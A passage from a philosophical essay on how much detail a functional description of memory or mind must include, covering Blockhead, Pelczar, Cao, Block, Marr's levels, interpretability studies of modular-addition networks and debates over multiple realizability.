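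Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson argue that Jones's twin lacks the right link between earlier and later thoughts. What Jones thinks on Tuesday grows out of what he saw and thought on Monday. Monday's events determine which page of the table his twin uses on Tuesday, but they don't affect what the page contains, because its author wrote it in advance. Everyone knows that beliefs develop out of earlier beliefs and experiences, so a common-sense functionalist can include this in the role of belief. That fairly coarse clause about inner causes is enough to exclude Blockhead.

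### Pelczar's defence of inputs and outputs

In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar (2026) argues that Blockhead does think. He divides the brain into an input surface made of sensory neurons, an output surface made of motor neurons, and the internal wiring between them. In his view, beliefs, desires and intelligence are properties of the two surfaces, namely their states at various times and the output surface's dispositions to respond to earlier states of the input surface. He therefore holds that any system with the same input-output properties as your brain shares your beliefs, whether it contains neurons or an enormous set of spreadsheets. This description is very detailed about the surfaces but leaves out the wiring between them. Because it mentions neurons and their equivalents rather than limbs, it also covers people who are paralysed.

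His causal argument has two premises:

1. Our cognitive features are the ones primarily responsible for the behaviour, and the dispositions to behave, that we normally take as evidence of a mind.
2. The features primarily responsible for these are input-output features of our brains.

It follows that our cognitive features are input-output features. Pelczar uses "primarily responsible" to mean that the features are typically the immediate causes of the behaviour and directly sustain the dispositions. He regards the first premise as a platitude. But a belief, like a desire for ice cream, affects behaviour only together with other mental states, and it also produces further beliefs. We ordinarily count these inner effects as part of a belief's role, so it is doubtful that we ordinarily identify a belief by its immediate effect on behaviour. The second premise is also open to doubt. Gilbert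 Ryle held that brittleness is merely the fact that something breaks easily, not a cause of its breaking. If input-output dispositions are facts of this kind, the wiring causes the behaviour, rather than the dispositions. Pelczar answers that the wiring affects behaviour only through the input-output properties, and that different wiring with the same properties would leave the behaviour unchanged.

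His evolutionary argument runs as follows:

1. The primary evolved properties of our brains are cognitive properties.
2. The primary evolved properties of our brains are those by which they give our bodies advantageous dispositions to behave.
3. So our cognitive properties are those by which our brains give our bodies these dispositions.
4. The properties by which they do so are input-output properties.
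5. So our cognitive properties are input-output properties.

Pelczar sets aside functions such as breathing and temperature control, which the brain also evolved to regulate. A hare's white winter coat hides it from predators, whatever structure in the hairs makes it white. Similarly, natural selection favours useful behaviour, however the brain produces it. This supports the fourth step. But the first step requires "memory" and "intelligence" to name something like the whiteness rather than something like the structure of the hairs, which is the point in dispute. Pelczar acknowledges that he expects most resistance here. Someone who thinks that cognition depends partly on how a brain does its job can accept everything he says about evolution and still reject the first step.

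Pelczar therefore asks his opponents why the wiring should matter. Some answer that Blockhead isn't intelligent because searching a table is so wasteful. Pelczar makes the good point that warm-blooded animals still regulate their temperature even though they use more energy to maintain it than cold-blooded ones do, so a wasteful process could still be thinking.

Pelczar's reply to Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson is less convincing. He imagines a demon who writes down, before your birth, all the ways your brain might respond to its inputs. At each moment the demon checks your brain's earlier states and current input, then puts the brain into the right state for the next moment. Pelczar says you would still have beliefs, so it can't matter that Blockhead's table was written in advance. The example shows that writing the responses in advance doesn't by itself rule out beliefs. But your brain would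 still contain many interacting parts that the demon would have to take into account, whereas in Blockhead a single page number takes the place of all its beliefs.

The disagreement then depends on what reasoning is. Suppose someone believes that the rooster is crowing, and that if it is crowing, the sun is about to rise. Pelczar suggests that inferring that the sun is about to rise might require only a high probability of believing it, given the other two beliefs. Blockhead could meet that condition. It is much harder to see how Blockhead could meet a stronger condition that requires the first two beliefs to produce the third.

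Pelczar also defends his view against a case that seems to favour inner states. A surgeon finds a part of your brain that is in one state whenever you believe some claim and in another whenever you disbelieve it. She switches its state and simultaneously alters its connections so that nothing else in your brain changes. Pelczar denies that your belief has changed. The correlation came from normal brains, in which the part was connected to everything else, so we can't infer from it what the part would do on its own. This seems right, and it is a reason not to treat any inner correlate of a belief as the belief itself, but it doesn't show that the connections inside the brain are irrelevant.

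Even if Pelczar is right, someone still has to choose a grain. He holds that systems with similar input-output properties have similar thoughts, but he declines to say what makes two sets of properties similar enough. That gap would matter in practice, because a robot's sensors and motors won't match human neurons one for one. He also defines a brain's input-output properties so that the brain could have them even if nothing else existed. He therefore can't require a natural connection to the environment, and he needs another reason to exclude the sheikh's economy.

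Pelczar makes a weaker claim about consciousness, which is that the laws of nature ensure that brains with the same input-output properties have the same experiences. He imagines a switch that exchanges a person's visual cortex for a set of spreadsheets with the same inputs and outputs. If her experience changed each time someone flipped the switch, she would not notice, because her beliefs would stay the same. He thinks a sane and sober person couldn't miss such a change. The argument depends on his earlier conclusion that the wiring makes no difference to belief, so anyone who rejects that conclusion can reject this argument too.

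### A fine grain without prejudice

Cao also starts from the view that function is what matters, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In a familiar thought experiment, a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. This is easy to imagine if a neuron only collects signals and then either fires or stays silent, but brain cells do much more. Nitric oxide diffuses through brain tissue and affects neurons that have no direct connection with its source. Astrocytes, which are brain cells but not neurons, help regulate the connections between neurons. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between them.

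A full replacement for a neuron would have to detect and release such substances, modify itself with experience, and do all this at the right speed. Simulating the chemistry instead would be very demanding, since even one interaction between two proteins, lasting less than a millisecond, takes a massive amount of computation to simulate. Each further function reduces the range of materials that could perform them all. Cao concludes that Putnam's bet on multiple realizability was much less favourable than it looked. She also thinks philosophers are wrong to say that Blockhead has our functional organisation, because the laws of nature would prevent anything made like Blockhead from having it.

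Requiring a fine-grained match need not be prejudice against silicon. Cao doubts that silicon can do everything brain tissue does, but she would accept it if it could, whereas an identity theorist excludes it because it isn't brain tissue. Her view is therefore still functionalist, though she jokingly calls herself a "chauvinistic functionalist".

There is strong evidence that brain cells do all these things, but it is less clear how many of them belong to the role of any particular faculty. Caffeine blocks some of the receptors for adenosine, one of the brain's chemical signals, yet people who drink coffee can still remember things. The normal strength of that signal is therefore not essential to memory, though some sensitivity to adenosine might be. Cao replies in effect that the brain's functions are too entangled for us to separate the essential ones. By contrast, Mazviita Chirimuuta,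 another philosopher of neuroscience, argues that living tissue changes constantly while its functions persist, much as a tornado keeps its spiral shape, so scientists need descriptions at a middle level that leave out most cellular detail. Cao agrees that such descriptions would be valuable but is less confident that different physical systems could satisfy them.

Her doubts are mainly about whether the whole set of functions in a normal brain could be multiply realized. She is agnostic or even optimistic about multiple realization of a very specific capacity under restricted conditions, because far fewer functions matter, and she cites successful computer models of such capacities. So a network might share the role of human recall for word lists even if only living tissue could share the role of a whole human mind.

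### Biology beyond function

Block's recent view also treats biology as important. When a Google engineer said in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, Block responded that the only systems we are sure are sentient process information mainly by converting electrical signals into chemical ones and back, and that it would be foolish to assume this doesn't matter. He developed the idea in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025). According to Pelczar, Cao thinks biology is necessary because of what it does, whereas Block thinks it contributes something that isn't functional.

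If engineers somehow built a silicon brain that duplicated every function of a human one, including the effects of nitric oxide, Cao would have no remaining objection to attributing a mind to it. Block could still doubt that it was conscious, because he suggested as early as 1978 that the physical or chemical nature of our information processing might determine what our experiences are like. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), Schwitzgebel groups Block with the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith among those who emphasise biology. According to *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* (2026), Seth holds an intermediate position he calls "substrate flexibility".

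*Can artificial systems become conscious?* (2026) contains a common reply: a simulated process may differ physically from a biological one and still perform a similar function, so the physical difference alone doesn't show that biology is necessary. That is correct, but Block asks whether performing the function is enough. His own evidence is also limited, because all the systems we are sure are conscious are animals with a common ancestry that share many features besides electrochemical signalling. We can't tell from them which features consciousness needs.

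Block's doubt is about consciousness. More functional detail would not settle that doubt, so his view is not an argument for a finer grain.

### Warning signs

A description of a faculty is probably too coarse if a thermostat or a look-up table satisfies it. The learning heating controller discussed earlier, a close relative of the thermostat, satisfies "stores, retrieves and guides action". A look-up table satisfies a description if someone could meet every clause by writing all the responses in advance. Adding detail about behaviour won't rule out the table, because an author with unlimited time could write one whose responses match the human forgetting curve, show the best recall for its own answers and group neighbouring items together. The description has to include something about how the system produces its responses, such as the requirement that later states develop out of earlier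 ones. Pelczar would not count it against a description that a table satisfies it, so this test is only for those who share the usual verdict on Blockhead.

A description is probably too fine if a healthy but atypical human doesn't fit it. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man who could repeat long lists years after he had learned them. If a typical forgetting curve were essential to memory, this man would have had no memory, though his was extraordinary. Anatomical details can also make a description too fine. Pelczar cites a 2007 medical report on an office worker as evidence that normal thinking needs surprisingly little brain tissue. A description that requires only most of its clauses to be met is probably too fine if such people don't meet enough of them.

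The same clause can fail both tests. Requiring an exact forgetting curve excludes Luria's subject and admits a table written to reproduce the curve. The second test will also miss some excessive detail, because it reveals only details that vary among people. Every healthy human has neurons, so no human case could show that a description is wrong to require them.

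## Choosing a level of description

There are usually many descriptions between one so coarse that a look-up table satisfies it and one so fine that it excludes healthy people. Cognitive scientists often organise them with a scheme published by the neuroscientist David Marr in 1982. Marr held that any information processor can be described at three levels: the computational (what it computes), the algorithmic (the procedure it uses) and the implementational (its physical form).

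### Marr's levels and sorting

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) explains the levels with the example of sorting a list of names. At the computational level, a sorting program turns any list into an alphabetical one. At the algorithmic level, there are several ways to do this.

Suppose the list has eight names. Bubble sort and merge sort produce the same sorted list by different steps. Bubble sort goes through the list comparing each name with the next and swapping any pair that is in the wrong order. The first pass makes seven comparisons and moves the alphabetically last name to the end. Each later pass can stop one place earlier than the one before, so a full run makes 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 28 comparisons. Merge sort treats the names as eight lists of one and merges them in pairs. To merge two lists, it repeatedly compares the first remaining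 name in each and takes the earlier one. It makes 4 comparisons to form four lists of two, at most 6 to form two lists of four, and at most 7 to form the final list, for a total of at most 17.

A laptop running merge sort and a clerk merging piles of index cards follow the same algorithm but differ at the implementational level. Marr's own example was a cash register, which McClamrock (1991) discusses in *Marr's Three Levels*. A child who adds from right to left and carries digits may be using the cash register's algorithm in a very different physical form. If so, the child and the cash register match at the algorithmic level. Bubble sort and merge sort match only at the computational level.

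Marr's term "computational" is confusing because it refers to the task, not the steps of the computation. The steps can still matter to someone who cares only about the task, because some methods need far more of them than others. To sort a thousand names, a full bubble sort makes 499,500 comparisons, while merge sort makes fewer than 10,000.

### Levels as many-to-one maps

Coarse-graining means redescribing a system with less detail by treating some of its different states as the same. Physicists do this when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure, which groups together a vast number of arrangements of molecules. Chandaria and colleagues treat Marr's levels as two coarse-grainings, one after the other:

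**physical states → algorithmic states → functions computed**

The first arrow is a map, g, from each physical state to the algorithmic state it realises. The second is a map, h, from each algorithmic state to the function the system computes. Both maps are many-to-one. For example, g maps the laptop and the clerk to the same algorithmic state, and h maps bubble sort and merge sort to the same function.

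If two systems are in the same physical state, they must be in the same algorithmic state and compute the same function. Philosophers say that the coarser facts supervene on the finer ones, meaning that the coarser facts can't differ unless the finer ones do. But a system can change physically without changing its algorithm.

For the maps to work, a "state" has to include the system's whole organisation. You can't tell from a photograph of a half-sorted list which algorithm will finish sorting it. The responses the system would give also count, as in Block's China case.

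The maps make a modest form of multiple realisability true by definition, because they allow several states to fall into one group. They don't show that any particular states belong together. Whether a brain and a silicon chip realise the same algorithmic state of remembering depends on how much detail the algorithmic description contains and on what the chip can do. Chandaria and colleagues also distinguish having different realisers from being realisable in any material.

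### The critical level

The critical level is the coarsest level of description that keeps every difference relevant to the faculty. At any coarser level, two systems could look alike even though only one has the faculty. Any finer level distinguishes systems that don't differ in the faculty. For sorting, the critical level is the computational level. For merge sort, it is the algorithmic level, because bubble sort produces the same result.

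Chandaria and colleagues use their definition of the critical level for consciousness to reassess John Searle's argument that a simulation of a brain need not produce a mind, just as a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet. But a simulated pocket calculator does add. A simulation preserves the algorithm but not the material, so it reproduces calculation but not a storm. Searle's comparison therefore doesn't establish whether the mind is more like calculation or more like a storm. By the same reasoning, if the critical level for memory is algorithmic, a sufficiently accurate simulation of memory does remember.

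Taken literally, the definition gives a trivial result. The coarsest description that keeps every relevant difference simply divides all systems into those that have the faculty and those that lack it, which doesn't help anyone work out whether a bee has it. The definition is useful only if there is already a list of candidate levels, described in terms that don't mention the faculty.

When different parts of a theory need different amounts of detail, Chandaria and colleagues take the critical level to be the finest grain that any part requires, though they acknowledge that a single critical level is an idealisation. Suppose a theory of memory describes storage and retrieval as steps in an algorithm but also requires every trace to consist of strengthened connections between cells. That one clause makes the theory's critical level implementational. Lewis's rule is less strict here because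 it asks for only most of the clauses, so a machine could fail that one and still qualify.

### Five levels instead of three

Marr's implementational level covers everything below the algorithm, from the wiring of a chip to the life of an animal. Chandaria and colleagues divide it into three levels, making five in total, because theories of consciousness disagree about which part matters. Their second level corresponds to Marr's algorithmic one, despite its name.

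| Level | What the description includes | A theory of consciousness that relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Behavioural | Inputs and outputs | Analytic behaviourism, on which being conscious consists in behaving in certain ways |
| 2. Computational functional | Algorithms and information processing | Global workspace theory, on which conscious information is available throughout the system |
| 3. Intrinsic causal structure | How the physical parts affect one another | Integrated information theory, on which consciousness depends on how far those effects form a unified whole |
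| 4. Organismic | The functions of a living body | Anil Seth's theory, which ties experience to the body's regulation of itself |
| 5. Organism and environment | The body's dealings with its surroundings | Enactivism, on which experience depends on active engagement with the world |

Requiring a particular material does not add a separate level of description to a theory. For instance, Chandaria and colleagues treat Block's suggestion about biology as a restriction on what may realise the functional roles.

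There is nothing special about having five levels, since someone could always insert another between two of them. Chandaria and colleagues concede that "coarse-graining alone privileges no particular set". They include a level only if some serious theory relies on it and the properties in that theory can't be expressed at the next coarser level. They would add a sixth if a new theory required one. They use the levels in a probability model that combines confidence in the theories with evidence about particular systems, and listing the levels that theorists defend is reasonable for that purpose.

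The list is an imperfect guide to a faculty's actual critical level. It would omit the right level if nobody had yet proposed the right theory. It also comes from debates about consciousness, and debates about memory might distinguish different levels. Theories at the same level can also disagree about detail, as do several rival theories of consciousness that belong to the second level but describe different kinds of processing.

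The levels also differ in more than grain. McClamrock separates two changes that Marr's scheme treats as one. The first divides the parts of a system into smaller parts, and the second describes the same parts in relation to their surroundings. In a carburettor, for example, the same air valve is a choke if it is above the fuel jets and a throttle if it is below them. We couldn't work out which it is by examining the valve alone, however closely. Moving to the fifth level is the second kind of change, because it brings in the surroundings. A comparison at that level therefore needs a wider description, but not necessarily a finer one.

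### Role and realiser at every level

The philosopher William Lycan objected to the idea that a mind has one functional level and one physical level beneath it. Johnson (2009) explains Lycan's view in *An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities*, using Lycan's invented example of a face recogniser. One part works out the angle of the face, an analyser encodes its features, and a "librarian" compares the code with those in storage. The analyser consists of a projector, which casts a grid on the face, and a scanner, which records each square as light or dark. The scanner contains a light meter, which uses chemicals that react to light.

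The analyser helps to realise face recognition, but it also has a role of its own, which the projector and scanner realise, and the scanner has a role too. "Role" and "realiser" are therefore relative terms, like "parent" and "child". Lycan thought that descriptions in terms of purpose also fade by degrees. It is much more natural to say what a librarian is for than what a molecule is for, but there is no single step at which purpose disappears. If he is right, a functionalist who says that two systems must match "at the functional level" hasn't said how closely they must match. Even "neuron" can name a role, which is why Cao could ask what a replacement for a neuron would have to do.

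Johnson objects that Lycan confuses two hierarchies that should be kept separate, one of things and one of descriptions. Cells are made of molecules, but a gene is a segment of DNA under another description. Similarly, he argues, a psychological capacity is nothing besides the neural activity, so it isn't a large object with neural parts. This is a fair criticism of Lycan's picture of nature, but it doesn't affect the point about grain, because grain belongs to descriptions. For example, merging two lists is one way to realise sorting, and various sequences of machine instructions can in turn realise merging.

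McClamrock makes a similar point about computers. We can describe one machine by its logic gates, its machine code, its program in a higher-level language or the accounting task it performs. A program may also run on a simulated machine inside another program. A system may therefore have many algorithmic levels, and how many it has is an empirical question. He keeps Marr's distinction as three kinds of question we can ask at any of these levels: how the procedure works, what it contributes to the larger system, and what carries out its basic steps.

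### Adding numbers on a circle

Small neural networks that add numbers show how much descriptions at "the algorithmic level" can differ in detail. The task is addition modulo n, adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by n. Clocks use n = 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. Trained networks often give each number a position on a circle. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one such network used the circle, and Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks sometimes use it differently.

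In the clock algorithm, the network adds the angles of the two numbers and reads off the answer at the resulting angle. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of their positions on the circle, which usually lies inside the circle.

Imagine the numbers 0 to 11 on a clock face of radius 1, with 0 at the top. The three sums in the table all have the answer 0.

| Sum | Clock: angles added | Pizza: positions averaged |
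|---|---|---|
| 5 + 7 | At 0 | 0.87 from the centre, towards 6 |
| 11 + 1 | At 0 | 0.87 from the centre, towards 0 |
| 3 + 9 | At 0 | At the centre |

The clock always gives the same point for the same answer. The pizza gives opposite points for 5 + 7 and 11 + 1, which have the same answer, so it needs a further step. The averages of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, and each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the circle, hence the name. The angle of the average is either half the sum of the two angles or exactly opposite. Doubling that angle gives the right answer in both cases, because a half turn doubled is a full turn. A network can approximate this doubling with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

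The two algorithms need different operations. Adding angles requires multiplication, as in the formula cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and a transformer's attention can supply this. Averaging requires only addition, and ordinary units can produce the absolute values. If a and b are the inputs and c is a possible answer, the scores that c receives are:

- **Clock:** cos(w(a + b − c))
- **Pizza:** |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

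Here w is 2πk/n, and k is the frequency, a whole number that fixes the order of the numbers around the circle. An ordinary clock has k = 1. The extra factor in the pizza score depends on how far apart the inputs are. It is zero for both 3 + 9 and 2 + 8, whose answer is 10. Both averages lie at the centre of the circle, so the pizza score can't distinguish the two sums.

The networks in the experiments use odd values of n, usually 59, so no two numbers are exactly opposite and the extra factor never reaches zero, although it can fall to about 0.027. Networks also use several circles with different frequencies, so inputs that are almost opposite on one circle can be closer together on another.

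### Evidence for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer that learned its own attention with one whose attention weighted the inputs equally. Both learned to add modulo 59 and gave the same final answers, so the difference between them had to be in their internal computations.

One test measured how each possible answer's score responded to a small change in each of the two inputs. In the pizza algorithm, the score should respond the same way to both inputs because only the average of their positions matters. The match was 99 per cent in the network with equal attention and 33 per cent in the other. As the two formulas predict, the score for the right answer also depended strongly on the distance between the inputs in the equal-attention network and much less in the other. When the researchers kept only one circle in the equal-attention network, the pizza formula explained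 about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75 per cent.

Removing circles also affected the two networks differently. With three circles, the equal-attention network was right 91.4 per cent of the time and the other network 100 per cent. With one circle, the equal-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent.

Next, they trained many networks with intermediate amounts of learned attention. Networks with little of it mostly used the pizza algorithm and those with more mostly used the clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Some may have been hybrids that used different circles in different ways. Only about a third of the one-layer networks passed a strict test for having circles, so clock and pizza are not a complete list. Still, the measurements are good evidence that training on one task can produce more than one procedure.

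### The case for a single algorithm

The discovery seemed to count against the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on similar tasks develop similar solutions. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) replied that the clock and the pizza are both versions of one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

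The exact theorem breaks a large problem into smaller ones. To add 50 and 51 modulo 91, we can use the fact that 91 = 7 × 13. Modulo 7, the inputs are 1 and 2, which add up to 3. Modulo 13, they are 11 and 12, which add up to 10. Each small sum narrows the answer to a set of equally spaced numbers, and the only number from 0 to 90 in both sets is 10.

This doesn't work for 59, which is prime, but a circle can narrow the possibilities in a similar way by grouping numbers that are close together on it. Zhong and colleagues' equal-attention network used the frequencies 17, 3 and 44. On the circle with frequency 17, the neighbours of 10 are 3 and 17. On the circle with frequency 3, they are 49 and 30. If the right answer is 10, the first circle gives high scores to 3, 10 and 17, and the second to 49, 10 and 30, so only 10 scores high on both. Real units respond to wider neighbourhoods, and their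 responses weaken with distance. The network therefore adds up the scores from all its circles and outputs the number with the highest total. McCracken and colleagues call these neighbourhoods approximate cosets, after the equally spaced sets in the exact theorem.

They also proved a result about how many circles are necessary. If m is the number of frequencies and the network picks them at random, then the right answer beats every rival by more than a fraction δ of its own score, with probability at least ρ, provided that

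**m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).**

Five frequencies are enough for a 90 per cent chance that the correct answer will exceed every other answer by a tenth when n = 59, and nine are enough when n = 5,900. The number of frequencies needed grows roughly with the logarithm of n, as does the largest number of smaller problems the exact theorem can divide a sum into.

In experiments with transformers and simpler networks of one to four layers, the number of frequencies did grow in this way, for both prime and composite n. McCracken and colleagues could also replace the first layer's units with simple waves, usually without losing accuracy. Later layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula. When n was 66, the networks tended to use frequencies that share a factor with 66, for which the exact sets are available. This is the most distinctive evidence, because a theory about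 clocks or pizzas alone does not obviously explain this tendency.

One exception is that one-layer networks that don't learn positions for their inputs use about n/2 frequencies, far more than the logarithm of n, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. Their mathematics also assumes that each unit uses a single frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training need not produce this in a network with only one unit. Because that network is much smaller than the ones in these experiments, the result limits the theory more than it weakens the experimental findings.

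The shared algorithm is hard to place in Marr's scheme. McCracken and colleagues call it an abstract algorithm, but in an appendix they assign it to Marr's computational level. It is more detailed than a description at that level, because a look-up table with 59 × 59 entries would also add correctly but would not use any circles. It is still less detailed than a full account of the clock or the pizza.

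| Description | Clock network | Pizza network | Look-up table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds modulo 59 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Combines scores from several circles | Yes | Yes | No |
| Averages the two positions | No | Yes | No |
| Uses the frequencies 17, 3 and 44 | Perhaps | Perhaps | No |

Every row below the first describes how the system adds, so each could claim to be the algorithmic level.

### Does the clock exist?

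Several of the same researchers later made the stronger claim, in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), that the networks in the 2023 experiments barely differ even at a fine grain. They grouped the first-layer units by frequency and examined the shape formed by each group's combined inputs, rather than examining units one by one. A pizza should produce a filled disc, and a clock should produce a circle. They found a disc in both kinds of transformer, including a supposed clock network downloaded from the original study. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

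The abstract algorithm covers both the clock and the pizza by leaving out what distinguishes them, so it would apply even if trained networks used both. The later reply is that the networks never differed in the way people thought, which is a claim about what happens inside them and could be false.

The evidence for it is substantial, with 703 trained networks of each of four designs, but some differences remain. The two kinds of transformer were very similar in which inputs made their units respond most strongly. But they differed on the 2023 test of whether scores respond equally to both inputs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues themselves call this a "very strong difference", though no single test always told the two kinds apart. They also found that some units in the supposed clock networks contain an extra component that depends on the sum of the inputs, as a clock would require. Pure clocks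 may therefore be rare or absent, but some networks still seem to work partly like one.

Their fourth design, a simpler network that receives its two inputs side by side, formed a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) instead of a disc. Here too, they move to a coarser description so that they can still call the solution the same. Their reasons are that flattening the torus in a certain way gives the disc, and that all four designs turn a pair of positions into a single position on a circle.

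He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, offer another description, "majority vote". They trained a two-layer network with 512 units to add modulo 23. Each unit settled on one frequency, and together they covered all 11 available. A single unit's answer is unreliable, but the errors cancel when the units' outputs are combined. "Majority vote" doesn't obviously mean the same as "approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem", although both describe single-frequency units whose combined scores pick out the sum. The new description explains how unreliable units produce a reliable answer, whereas the older one explains why a few frequencies can be enough.

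### Same for what purpose

Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends partly on what we want to explain. Whether a network adds angles or averages positions makes no difference to explaining why the number of frequencies grows so slowly with n, so for that purpose we shouldn't insist on two algorithms. The difference matters a great deal for predicting which sums will fail after someone removes all but one circle. It would also matter to an engineer connecting the first half of one network to the second half of another, since a component that works only when 5 + 7 and 11 + 1 produce the same point would fail if it received opposite points. Stricter standards, such as Zenon Pylyshyn's strong equivalence, which requires the same algorithm and the same basic operations, would count a pure clock and a pure pizza as different.

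In a similar argument among psychologists in 1985, Donald Broadbent described traditional psychological models as algorithmic and neural network models as their implementation, while James McClelland and David Rumelhart claimed the algorithmic level for their networks. McClamrock thinks there was no point in arguing over which was really the algorithmic level, because there may be several. He still thinks some descriptions are better than others, since a description can be too coarse to approximate what the system does, or so fine that irrelevant detail obscures the important processes. An adding machine that makes mistakes only with astronomically large numbers is still an adder for most purposes, but one that makes mistakes with every number above 7 probably isn't.

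The facts about the networks therefore constrain the choice of description, but they don't determine what we want to explain. Once we have decided what to explain, we can test whether a description leaves out something that matters. Researchers can do this using causal abstraction, which checks whether changes inside a network have the effects that a simpler model predicts.

The level of description for adding machines can safely vary with our interests, because nobody needs a final verdict on whether a clock and a pizza are the same kind of adding machine. Functionalism about the mind seems to need a more definite answer. If the grain of memory's role varied with our interests, a bee could have memory by an ecologist's standard and lack it by a psychologist's. A functionalist could accept that result and say that "memory" names a family of roles, some coarser than others. Anyone who wants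 a single answer has to find something about memory itself, or about the science of memory, that makes one purpose the right one for choosing the grain.

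## Rules proposed for fixing the grain

Philosophers and scientists have proposed several rules that might settle how much detail must match. One is to describe minds and brains in equal detail. Others keep only the details that make a difference to a chosen effect, only those that natural selection favoured, or only those needed to predict what the system will do next. These rules come mostly from debates about multiple realizability or emergence, but each limits how much detail a role can contain.

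### Equal detail for minds and brains

Putnam counted hunger as a single state in people and octopuses but took their brains to be in different states. Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, object that this compares hunger coarsely and brains finely. Hungry people and hungry octopuses both look for food, but they look for different foods, in different ways and under different conditions. Bechtel and Mundale argue that we should compare hunger and brains at the same level of detail. If we ignore these differences in hunger, we should also ignore similar differences between the brains, and we may then find one kind of brain state to go with one kind of hunger. In a longer article with the same title, Bechtel and Mundale (1999) call the mismatch in detail a methodological error.

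In *Computation and Multiple Realizability*, Miłkowski applies the rule to two old IBM computers, the 709, which used vacuum tubes, and the 7090, which used transistors. The 709 was about six times slower, and the two broke down in different ways, even though they could run the same programs and so look like a perfect example of one function in two materials.

| | What the machines do | How they are built |
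|---|---|---|
| Coarse description | Run the same programs | Same logical diagram |
| Fine description | Run at different speeds and break down differently | Tubes in one, transistors in the other |

In each row, the machines match in both function and construction or in neither. They count as two realisations of one function only if we take the function from the top row and the construction from the bottom row.

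Bechtel and Mundale's evidence that neuroscientists describe brains coarsely comes from brain mapping. In the early twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann divided the human cortex into 47 areas by cell type and layer thickness. He drew on 55 mammal species and gave the same number to areas he thought corresponded across species. In 1991, Daniel Felleman and David van Essen distinguished 32 visual areas in the macaque monkey. Patterns of connection helped them identify nearly all of these areas, and cell structure only a minority. About half could be distinguished by an orderly map of the visual field. Connections and maps matter to how an area processes information, so these researchers were already using function to decide what counts as one area. They were also studying monkeys largely to understand human sight.

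Brain-injury and brain-imaging studies both assume that different people's brains have much in common. Neurologists infer from one patient's damage what the same area does in other people. Imaging researchers fit many brains to a common set of coordinates and average the results, which would not be very informative if the brains differed too much.

This is good evidence that mammalian brains are alike in useful ways, but it is weaker evidence against multiple realizability. *Testing Multiple Readability* points out that Bechtel and Mundale rely on homologous structures, which different species inherited from a common ancestor. Human and macaque visual areas could be alike because of that ancestry, even if quite different structures could also support sight. A better test would use traits that evolved separately. *Brain lesions and multiple realization* calls Bechtel and Mundale's reading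 of the evidence from injuries an overinterpretation. If damage to one area impairs sight in everyone, the area matters in everyone, but it need not work in exactly the same way in each person.

Artificial networks are even harder to fit into the rule. A network might perform executive functions, such as control over one's own thinking, that in people depend partly on the prefrontal cortex. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, consider the reply that such a network has a prefrontal cortex in a very coarse sense. "Prefrontal cortex" would then name a role that silicon or alien tissue could play, which is what Putnam originally said about mental states.

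### Measuring equal detail

To follow the rule, we also need a way to tell when two descriptions are equally detailed. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa raised this difficulty in an online discussion, *What is "the grain problem"?* He understands how descriptions of the mind become finer, as in going from vision to colour vision to colour vision based on three types of receptor. But he can't see what the matching series for brains would be. It can't be the one from brain cells to neurons to pyramidal cells, although each of these is a type of the one before.

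Brandon Towl replied that a coarse description might give the statistical properties of a whole network, and a fine one its actual connections. Aizawa objected that a particular set of connections isn't a kind of statistical property in the way that colour vision is a kind of vision. Pete Mandik then suggested two parallel series of kinds:

| Mental process | Neural process |
|---|---|
| Seeing | Processing beyond the retina |
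| Identifying an object by sight | Processing in the ventral stream, a visual pathway in the cortex |
| Identifying an object by its colour | Processing in V4, an area in that pathway |

Aizawa thought this made some sense but not enough. Bechtel and Mundale need a series coarse enough at one end to cover hunger in both people and octopuses, and fine enough at the other to pick out one person's hunger at one moment. Mandik's series describes mammalian anatomy, so it doesn't cover octopuses.

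Even if we had complete series of mental and neural descriptions, each ordered from coarse to fine, nothing would make a step in one equal to a step in the other. We could call two descriptions equally fine whenever they correspond one to one, but that would guarantee that each mental kind has one neural kind, instead of helping us find out whether it does. Taken literally, the rule that both descriptions must be equally fine seems impossible to follow. A more useful rule would say which differences between particular systems matter.

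### Polger and Shapiro's stricter test

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro have tried to provide one. In an example of Shapiro's, two mechanical watches have springs of slightly different lengths, so one runs fast and the other slow. They are not different realisations of a watch, since the difference in the springs affects only how well they keep time. A digital watch does count as a different realisation because its mechanism differs in many other ways. Weiskopf, in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, quotes Polger's version of the test, which has four conditions:

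1. One system of classification, such as psychology, puts the two things in the same kind.
2. Another system, such as neuroscience, puts them in different kinds.
3. The features that separate them in neuroscience are among those that put them together in psychology.
4. The relevant neuroscientific differences between them are greater than the psychological ones.

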